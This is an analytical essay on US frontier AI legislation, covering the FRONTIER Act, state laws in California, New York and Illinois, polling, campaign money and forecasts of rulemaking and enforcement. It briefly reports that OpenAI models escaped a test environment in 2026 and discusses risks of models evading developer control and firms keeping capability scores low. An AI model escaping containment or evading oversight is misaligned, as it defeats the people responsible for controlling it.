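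The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the incident must involve a model helping someone build or release a weapon such as a pathogen, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses almost the same definition. The bill, which has three Republican sponsors, therefore takes its central concept from a law that Democrats wrote, while limiting what California can do with it.

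Sponsorship is weak evidence of wider support, since two members can introduce almost any bill. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill-tracking page, listed no further action as of September. Still, the sponsors' choice of partners is informative. Hawley and Blumenthal are on opposite sides of their parties' usual disagreements about taxes and social policy, and the Kill Switch Act would give a Republican administration a new power over companies at a Democrat's suggestion.

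### Disputes within the parties

Party conflict alone doesn't explain why these bills have stalled, because preemption also divides each party internally. The June draft would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. A commission of House Democrats led by Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer rejected it the day it was released, saying that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment", according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The AFL-CIO, the main federation of labor unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed its limits on states. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, nevertheless cited Trahan's work in September as an example of what the party was doing on AI.

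The Republican House majority leader, Steve Scalise, wanted preemption but said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee and its chairman for a bill, not to Obernolte. The *Washington Examiner* reported that Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". Obernolte and Trahan had offered a bipartisan compromise, but neither could count on their own party to accept it.

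LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best federal attempt so far at governing frontier AI but advised Congress not to pass it. It wanted narrower limits on state laws and somewhat stronger federal powers. The exchange that Obernolte and Trahan proposed resembles the chemicals deal of 2016. Disagreeing about the terms of such a deal is different from disagreeing about whether to regulate.

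The Senate talks ran into a similar problem. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, had been working with Klobuchar on a bill that built on one they had moved through committee in the previous Congress, and Cruz, the Commerce Committee chairman, joined them. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, did not take part, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). She wants independent testing and opposes preemption if the federal standard is weak. An agreement between Cruz and Klobuchar would therefore not have secured the support of the committee's Democrats.

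*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in late September that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said that without bipartisan agreement, his committee could not take up a bill until after the election. Around the same time, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance before the midterms concerned electricity costs, and called it relatively toothless.

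The choice of department also causes friction, though it matters less to voters. Trahan said her bill would put AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public could see the work, instead of in the national security agencies. The Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security a large role. Each choice changes which congressional committees oversee AI, and members of both parties protect their committees' jurisdiction, as they did with financial regulators after 2008.

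Concern about corporate power explains some alliances on AI better than the left-right divide does. In June 2026 Bernie Sanders, the left-wing Vermont senator, proposed that the government take a 50 percent stake in major AI companies. That same week, Trump said he was discussing government stakes with them. In September, Sanders, Trahan and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon all spoke at the "Pro-Human AI Assembly". These politicians agree that a few companies have too much power or money, but they might not support the same safety law.

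### The White House and the AI companies

The parties differ most sharply among their leaders. After current and former employees of AI companies warned publicly in September 2026 that the companies' products might threaten humanity, Trump called the idea that AI would destroy humanity a hoax and said the only control AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would cost the United States its lead over China.

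Other senior Republicans didn't simply follow Trump. Tillis rejected the word "hoax", though he wanted the industry to design the rules before Congress put some of them into law. Thune kept working on his bill. But the president can veto bills, and until January the Speaker decides which ones reach the House floor, so opposition from either counts for more than opposition from other members.

The administration has not opposed every safety measure. A few days before Obernolte and Trahan released their draft in June, Trump signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity. The White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Unlike a statute, which would also bind his successors, an executive order leaves the president free to change the policy later.

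Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, disagree about whether companies that ask for regulation can be trusted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. He also suggested companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic would use the rules to protect itself from competitors. He had made a similar accusation in October 2025.

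Companies sometimes seek rules that hurt their rivals, and a training restriction written with one company's methods in mind could do that. But Sacks's objection doesn't fit the main bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, very well. The bill bases duties on a developer's size and exempts startups, so most of the costs would fall on companies like Anthropic. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, so the plan looks less like one company's attempt to gain an advantage over the others. The three companies could still share an interest in keeping out new competitors.

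### California, New York and Illinois

All three states with frontier AI laws had Democratic governors and legislatures when they passed them. The laws rely on transparency, published safety plans and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the conservative-leaning think tank American Enterprise Institute.

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, after several prominent Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had opposed it. In September 2025, Newsom signed Wiener's less strict SB 53, which protects whistleblowers and requires companies to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. Because Democrats firmly control California's government, disagreements within the party determined what became law.

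Many Republicans voted for New York's RAISE Act, which was sponsored by two Democrats, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. In the Assembly, all 95 Democrats who voted supported it, and Republicans split 24 to 22 in favor. In the Senate, all 21 Republicans who voted supported it, and one Democrat cast the only vote against it. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law and signed it in December 2025, shortly after Trump's order against state AI laws. From January 2027, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

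Illinois has the strictest of the three laws on audits. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would also require independent audits, so its Republican sponsors are closer to Illinois than to California on this issue.

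State Republicans have also sought to regulate AI. Republican-led Texas passed a law in 2025 that bans AI systems designed to encourage self-harm or crime, although it doesn't impose duties on frontier developers as the laws above do. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia introduced a bill in 2026 requiring public safety plans for frontier models, and the Republican White House told the state's senators that it opposed the bill.

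The state laws also don't show whether a closely divided legislature could pass the same rules. Martín Vilató found that polarization slowed climate bills in such legislatures. The New York votes are the best sign that frontier AI differs from climate, because many Republicans voted for a bill that would have passed without them.

### What voters say about regulation

Large majorities of voters in both parties favor AI regulation in general. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Even if the other 9 percent were all Republicans, and Republicans made up 30 percent of the sample, 70 percent of Republicans would still want guardrails. But the question mentioned no tradeoffs, and "guardrails" can mean anything from a published safety plan to a ban on training.

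In two 2025 surveys, the gap between the parties depended on the question. Gallup's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (2025) asked about a trade-off between safety and speed, while Pew Research Center asked about concern and trust in the government.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Are you more concerned than excited about AI in daily life? (Pew) | 51% | 50% |
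| Should the country keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly? (Gallup) | 88% | 79% |
| Do you have at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively? (Pew) | 36% | 54% |

Pew counts people who lean toward a party with its supporters, so its figures aren't strictly comparable with Gallup's. On the third question, Republicans were more confident than Democrats in government regulation, the reverse of the usual pattern. This probably reflects who would regulate, since Trump was president at the time. If trust follows the presidency, as it did with federal vaccination advice, the gap could reverse after the next change of president even if no one's views on AI change.

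These 2025 surveys were conducted before Trump called AI risk a hoax, and a cue like that from a party leader could widen the gap. But AI companies' employees and executives are warning about the risk too, which gives Republican voters a source of information besides the president and Democratic politicians.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and investors spent heavily on the midterms in support of both parties. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict state regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It set up separate committees to support Democrats and Republicans. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which favors regulation. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris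 Stewart, a Republican, lead its network, which also supports candidates from both parties.

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first major target when he ran for Congress in a heavily Democratic part of Manhattan. One of its early advertisements attacked him over work his former employer, Palantir, had done for immigration authorities, not over AI. In a primary, a group can use an advertisement like that to punish a politician for regulating AI without persuading any voter that AI regulation is a bad idea.

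AI companies' political spending may be less effective than the crypto industry's was before the stablecoin law, because AI companies disagree about what they want. Because they fund both parties, neither has a clear financial reason to adopt a single position. The spending could deepen divisions within each party, particularly in safe seats, where the primary decides who goes to Congress.

### Democrats in control of Congress, Trump in the White House

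Democrats won majorities in both the House and the Senate in November 2026 (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). They take control in January 2027, and Trump remains president until January 2029, so any federal AI law in those two years will have to pass under divided government.

Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026). If all 56 voted for a bill, they would need four Republicans to end debate and 11 to override a veto. Hawley and a few others might supply the four. The other seven would have to defy a president of their own party, and the override would also need two-thirds of the House.

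Senate Democrats are already arguing about how to organize AI oversight. In September, while Republicans still expected to keep their majority, Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee on AI (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). John Hickenlooper of Colorado took up the idea in his November 19 letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two candidates for majority leader. Van Hollen answered with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers and more oversight by existing committees. In the House, Lieu had privately suggested a select committee before the election.

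A temporary committee could bring together expertise now spread across commerce, energy, security and labor. Such a committee usually can't send bills to the floor unless the chamber gives it that power, and the standing committees have strong reasons to resist giving up their own. The disagreement is mostly about who in the party leads on AI, and it could use up some of the two years Democrats have before the next presidential election.

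The Democrats' plans overlap with the bipartisan bills. Van Hollen wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create. Hickenlooper wants outside evaluators and rules on cyberattacks and biological threats. He also suggests considering a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems on their own. Such a ban would go well beyond the FRONTIER Act, and no Republican has signed the letter with him.

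Hickenlooper's letter also gives a political reason for acting. He calls the next two years an "audition" and expects a select committee to help by "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". This is the competition for credit that Frances Lee describes. Republican senators who would support independent testing on its merits have less reason to vote for it if Democrats plan to campaign on it in 2028.

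## What the evidence predicts for AI oversight

Congress has about an even chance of passing a general law on frontier AI in the next two years. The agency that carries it out will probably start late and understaffed, though most companies will comply. Polarization may do more damage after a law passes than before, because the first rules may still be unfinished when a new president takes office in January 2029.

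### How fast Congress could act

The even odds come from Curry and Lee's list of majority parties' priorities, about half of which failed completely. AI will almost certainly be among the next majority's priorities, since Senate Democrats are already debating how to set up guardrails quickly, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). Few of the earlier priorities concerned technical risks, so the base rate is only a starting point. The heads of three leading AI companies have backed a slowdown, which raises the odds, because a polarized Congress has regulated finance when the industry wanted it to. The odds are lowered by the president, who calls the danger a hoax and can veto the bill.

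The table applies the pace of earlier laws to AI, counting from July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment.

| Earlier law | Starting point | Time to enactment | Same pace for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank Act | Lehman's bankruptcy, 2008 | 22 months | May 2028 |
| Stablecoin law | TerraUSD's collapse, 2022 | 38 months | September 2029 |
| Chemicals reform | Asbestos ruling, 1991 | 25 years | 2051 |

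AI changes a lot within any of these periods. Two years ago, people knew it mainly for tasks like research and image generation, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026), and frontier models now write their own internal code. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve every task and the best models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted to the company's models and 70.3 percent on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). One benchmark can't measure danger, but a law written around what models could do in March would have been out of date by the November midterms.

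Once a law passes, agencies have to write the rules that implement it. In Bednar's data on significant rules from the first terms of Bush, Obama and Trump, agencies took an average of 488 days to get from a published proposal to a final draft for White House review. Some very slow rules pull that average up, so a typical rule is probably quicker. At the average pace, an agency would have to publish its proposal by September 2027 to reach that stage before the next inauguration. If Congress takes as long to pass an AI law as it took to pass Dodd-Frank, the next administration will write the rules.

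It is safer to predict that the rules under an AI law will be late than to predict whether the law will pass, because rules ran late under presidents of both parties and in Europe. A law signed in 2027 with its main rules in force by mid-2028 would be good evidence against the prediction of lateness. The forecast of gridlock wouldn't apply in a country like Britain, where the question would be whether the next government kept the law.

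### How long AI stays bipartisan

Optimists argue that opinion on AI does not yet follow party lines, so a law can pass before it does. Republican votes for New York's RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act's three Republican sponsors are evidence for this view. So is a letter to the White House on AI safety and cyber threats from Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who took no part in Cruz's talks, and the South Dakota Republican Mike Rounds (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). But the letter only asks the administration to act and does not commit either senator to a bill.

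The main reason for doubt is that voters have noticed AI. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) cites exit polls in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centers, which many people know from disputes over electricity bills, so it doesn't measure fear of dangerous models. But the result does mean that AI is no longer an obscure subject, and laws on obscure subjects get the most votes from the minority party.

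Opinion on Covid vaccines split along party lines within months. Trump's "hoax" remark could have a similar effect on opinion about AI oversight, though every voter had to decide whether to get vaccinated, and a law on frontier models doesn't require a personal decision like that, so fewer people need to take a side.

Bipartisan interest isn't enough by itself, either. As Senate majority leader in 2023, Chuck Schumer sought support from both parties for AI legislation, but no general law followed. Hickok and Rotenberg criticize him for holding much of the work behind closed doors. Politicians often find it easier to make concessions in private, so the secrecy may not be why the effort failed.

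The first recorded votes of 2027 will be a good test of whether Congress has divided along party lines on AI oversight. If an AI testing bill with Republican sponsors reaches the House floor and only a handful of Republicans vote for it, that division has already happened. If a quarter of Republicans vote for it despite the president's position, the optimists have a strong case.

### What a distrustful Congress would write

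Research predicts that an AI oversight law passed under divided government would be detailed and have several enforcers. Legislators who distrust the president also have a reason to keep state laws as a backup. This prediction deserves moderate confidence. Several datasets support the findings on detail and fragmentation, but much of the evidence comes from decades when the parties were less polarized. The FRONTIER Act is a partial test, because sponsors from both parties introduced it while Republicans controlled Congress.

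The bill fits the prediction about detail. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office, it defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and gives the Commerce Department only "narrow" power to write rules. The department could raise the threshold but not lower it. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given ability each year, matching a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2027 would take only 5 × 10²⁵ in 2029, and the new model would fall outside the law. Only Congress could correct this, which leaves the law open to policy drift.

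The proposal also fits the evidence on enforcement. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and receive incident reports, and private verifiers licensed by the department would assess the largest developers. The US attorney general and any state attorney general who opts in could seek penalties. Emergency orders are the exception, since only the commerce secretary could suspend a model because of an imminent catastrophe.

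The prediction fails on state laws. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports, and the summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. States would keep their general laws, their child-protection laws and their power to regulate companies that use AI. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation also objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations (ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*), although California's law protects them.

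Senate negotiators were moving in the same direction in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that combined a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models with an override of state AI laws. Both chambers therefore seem to have reached a trade like the 2016 chemicals deal. The need to win votes can outweigh distrust of the president.

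Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The full text will be a fairer test of the theory, because she was revising the bill after her party had won Congress and while Trump still controlled the agencies. If it gives the Commerce Department more discretion and the states less authority than the July bill did, the theory will have failed under conditions where it should hold.

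Courts could hinder AI oversight whoever is president. The commerce secretary would have to justify an emergency order at a hearing. Verifiers would judge whether a developer's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A similar weighing of costs helped to defeat the EPA's asbestos ban, and Congress removed it from the agency's risk decisions in 2016. It will be harder to weigh a model's benefits against a disaster that has never happened than it was to estimate the deaths from asbestos roof coatings.

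### The federal AI center

The Commerce Department already has a small unit that evaluates advanced models. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If one specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and overheads, the whole budget would cover 40 specialists and leave nothing for computers.

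The center has also lost two directors. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of the center's parent agency took over as acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October the administration planned to have three senior officials report to the White House, whose staff cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). The center has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

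Party conflict explains little of this, because one administration made all these decisions. Some people think working closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money, while critics fear the White House will soften the center's findings to suit the industry. Bednar found that tight presidential control of rulemaking didn't make up for low capacity, which supports the critics. A permanent director, a larger budget and a return to publishing by the end of 2027 would prove the critics wrong.

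The bills might not solve the staffing problem. Trahan and Obernolte's June draft would have established the center in law, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary (*GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, from Representative Lori Trahan's office). It also authorized $100 million a year for three years and let the center pay technical experts above the ordinary federal scale, according to the LessWrong article *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The July bill creates the new under secretary in one line and provides no money, no special hiring power and very little power to charge fees. The under secretary would start without a staff and have to write three sets of rules within 180 days, little more than a third of the average time for a significant rule.

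Higher salaries helped the SEC keep its Republican attorneys, so besides attracting engineers, special pay could make an AI office less vulnerable to the charge that it works for one party.

The choice of department also matters. On Bednar's measure of policymaking capacity, the Energy Department, which would run the Hawley–Blumenthal testing program, ranked among the ten strongest agencies. Homeland Security, the lead department in the AI Kill Switch Act, ranked last. The scores stop in 2021 and measure the ability to make policy, not to test software, but they are a reason for caution about giving Homeland Security the lead role.

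Almost everything the federal government now does to test frontier models could change in 2029 without a vote in Congress. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) describes Trump's June 2026 order, which relies on voluntary reviews. House Science Committee Republicans (2026) drafted a bill that would require the Commerce Department to set up a center within 60 days. The bill would protect the center's existence but not its budget or director. In Krause and Lewis's data, earlier support seems to help agencies misaligned with a new president through that president's first year, but an office created in 2028 would not have that earlier support.

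The next president will almost certainly replace the leadership, but a policy reversal is much less certain because neither party has settled on a position. If a Democrat wins in 2028 and keeps Trump's testing arrangements, or a Republican wins and keeps a Democratic Congress's rules, AI oversight will not have followed the pattern of the solvent rules.

### A few companies instead of millions of people

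AI differs most from Covid in compliance. The FRONTIER Act's heaviest duties would fall on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue that spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Very few companies are that large, and all have lawyers who would advise obeying a rule whatever their executives think of the president.

The cost of complying with a rule probably matters more to these companies than its politics. The bill sets a maximum penalty of $1 million a day for each violation, or $365 million a year. An outside audit that costs $20 million is cheaper than three weeks of fines, so no company would skip it in the hope of repeal. But if a safety requirement delays a model at a cost of $2 billion, and an election is a year away, the company saves money on average by waiting when the chance of repeal is above about 18 percent. The reasoning is the same as in the factory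 filter example. Violating an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, or $3.65 billion a year, so waiting would cost more than the delay even if repeal were certain.

These sums hold only if somebody collects the fines. The attorney general answers to the president, who could tell the Justice Department to go easy on a friendly company. SEC attorneys have also won larger sanctions from defendants whose politics opposed their own. Weak or selective enforcement is therefore a bigger danger than defiance. Letting state attorneys general sue helps, although those who choose to may mostly belong to the party opposing the president.

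Two other differences make AI harder to regulate. A company may want to comply but fail, as when models escape their test environments. And once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone with enough hardware can run and modify it, so compliance again depends on many people.

Trump asked the leading companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration hasn't said how it will monitor them. That is unlikely to reassure the public, since 74 percent of Americans in a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies. If a large developer openly defied a valid order, or if companies' incident reports became less detailed under a president they supported, party politics would matter more to compliance than these sums suggest.

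### Job losses before a law, or after it

Senator Hickenlooper already links jobs and AI safety. In a November letter, he laments that AI is "removing the first rung of the traditional career ladder" and asks for outside evaluation of models. If large job losses come before an AI law passes, Democrats may find it hard to vote for a bill that deals only with safety.

Suppose a bill on safety testing is worth 4 to Democrats and 2 to the Republicans whose votes it needs. After large job losses, unions and voters punish Democrats for an AI law that does nothing for workers, which lowers the bill's value to Democrats by 5. Adding job protection prevents that loss and raises the bill's value to Democrats by another 3, but lowers its value to the Republicans by 4.

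| Bill | Value to Democrats | Value to the needed Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only, before job losses | +4 | +2 |
| Testing only, after job losses | −1 | +2 |
| Testing and job protection, after job losses | +7 | −2 |

Only the first bill passes. The values are invented, and a severe shock could also change the Republicans' values. In the gridlock model, the separated Senate could not correct a small shift in a law's effect but could reverse most of a large one. Radical-right parties might also turn against AI if their voters lose work to it. Slow job losses are therefore probably the worst case for a safety law, because they give each party someone to blame without frightening the senators in the middle.

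If a law passes before the job losses, they threaten it less directly. Opponents would need 60 Senate votes to repeal it, so they would probably attack the agency's budget and leadership instead. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate companies that use AI, so a state could respond to layoffs without Congress having to amend the frontier law. The feedback loop is also weak. Rules against catastrophic accidents would do little to slow job losses, so weakening them would add little to the economic disruption.

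Chinese imports seem to have changed elections only after most of their growth was over, so Congress could pass a law in 2027 before AI has any similar effect. Party leaders, however, can change what voters believe about AI much faster than that. Confidence in these predictions should be low, because nobody has yet observed a wave of AI job losses. The simplest way to check them is to see whether Democrats are willing to pass an AI testing bill without job protection while young graduates struggle to find work.

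Passing a law early also has a drawback. The gridlock that makes the law hard to repeal makes it equally hard to correct mistakes, such as a threshold set too high.

### Designs that could survive a change of party

Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably can't protect the head of an AI regulator from dismissal. Congress could still create a board with members from both parties and require it to publish its test results, so that outsiders would notice if the work stopped. More independent agencies have more capacity in Bednar's data, but research he cites by Devins and Lewis found that federal executives rated the staff of independent commissions no more skilled than the staff of other agencies. Independence from the White House also makes it harder to test models for cyberattack and weapons risks, because that testing requires help from the intelligence agencies.

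Fees would protect an agency from the annual budget fight. If ten developers split a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $10 million a year. That is about 3 percent of yearly AI spending for the smallest company the bill would class as "large", and 0.3 percent for the smallest it would class as "very large". But an agency funded by ten companies can't easily afford to lose one, which gives each of them some influence. Fees with an expiry date also need a new vote to continue, as those under the chemicals law do, and a majority can cut an agency's funding through reconciliation, as Republicans did to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

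Fixed deadlines rarely make agencies punctual, but they let outsiders sue. EPA has to finish its overdue chemical evaluations this month because of a court order. But an agency that hurries risks losing in court because its evidence is thin. Deadlines work better when the law states what happens if the agency misses one.

An automatic trigger imposes a duty when something measurable happens, without a new vote or an official's decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, verifiers must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. Basing triggers on capability is difficult. The same model scored 70.3 or 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the setup, so companies and regulators would argue about which result counts. Companies would also have a reason to keep scores low.

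What happens to an emergency order when officials do nothing matters as much as what triggers it. Under the bill, a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary makes a fresh finding, so an administration that dislikes an order could let it expire. If orders instead lasted until the developer fixed the problem, a change of president would matter less, but a mistaken order could block a harmless model for months.

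Outside auditors would keep working whoever won the election. Under the FRONTIER Act, however, each of the largest developers would hire its own verifier, much as banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before 2008. A verifier known to be strict could lose clients. GAO's annual reports on whether verifiers are independent of the industry might expose the problem but wouldn't remove the incentive to be lenient. Congress could instead have the government assign verifiers and pay them from a common fund. That would reduce the conflict of interest, but an administration hostile to oversight could then assign lenient verifiers.

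Finally, Congress could set a national minimum and let states be stricter. If a president stopped enforcing the federal rules, California and New York would still have theirs. The July bill does nearly the reverse for frontier safety. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner. But limits on state laws are what the industry gets from the deal, and a bill without them may not get 60 votes in the Senate.

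The chemicals law suggests a compromise, because its pause on new state restrictions ends if EPA misses its deadline. An AI law could block state rules on frontier models only while the federal office has published its standards, kept its verifiers licensed and met its deadlines. Companies that want a single national standard would then have a reason to defend the office's budget whichever party is in power. Few states had chemical rules ready when EPA missed its deadline, but three already have laws on frontier AI.
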